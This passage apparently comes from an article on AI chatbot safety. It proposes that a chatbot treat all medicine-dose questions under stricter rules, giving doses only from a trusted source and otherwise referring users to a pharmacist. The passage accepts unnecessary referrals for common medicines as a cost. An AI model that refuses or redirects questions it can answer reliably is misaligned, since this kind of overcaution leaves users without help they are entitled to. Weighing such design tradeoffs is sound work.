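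A system has to recognise dangerous queries to treat them differently, but it can do this without having seen the exact query before. A question about a rare combination of medicines may be unique, but it is clearly a question about medicines. Google already restricts AI Overviews for whole kinds of query, and a chatbot could similarly apply stricter rules to all questions about doses. It would give a dose only if it had a trusted source, and would otherwise refer the user to a pharmacist. This would lead to some unnecessary referrals for common medicines that the model already answers questions about reliably.
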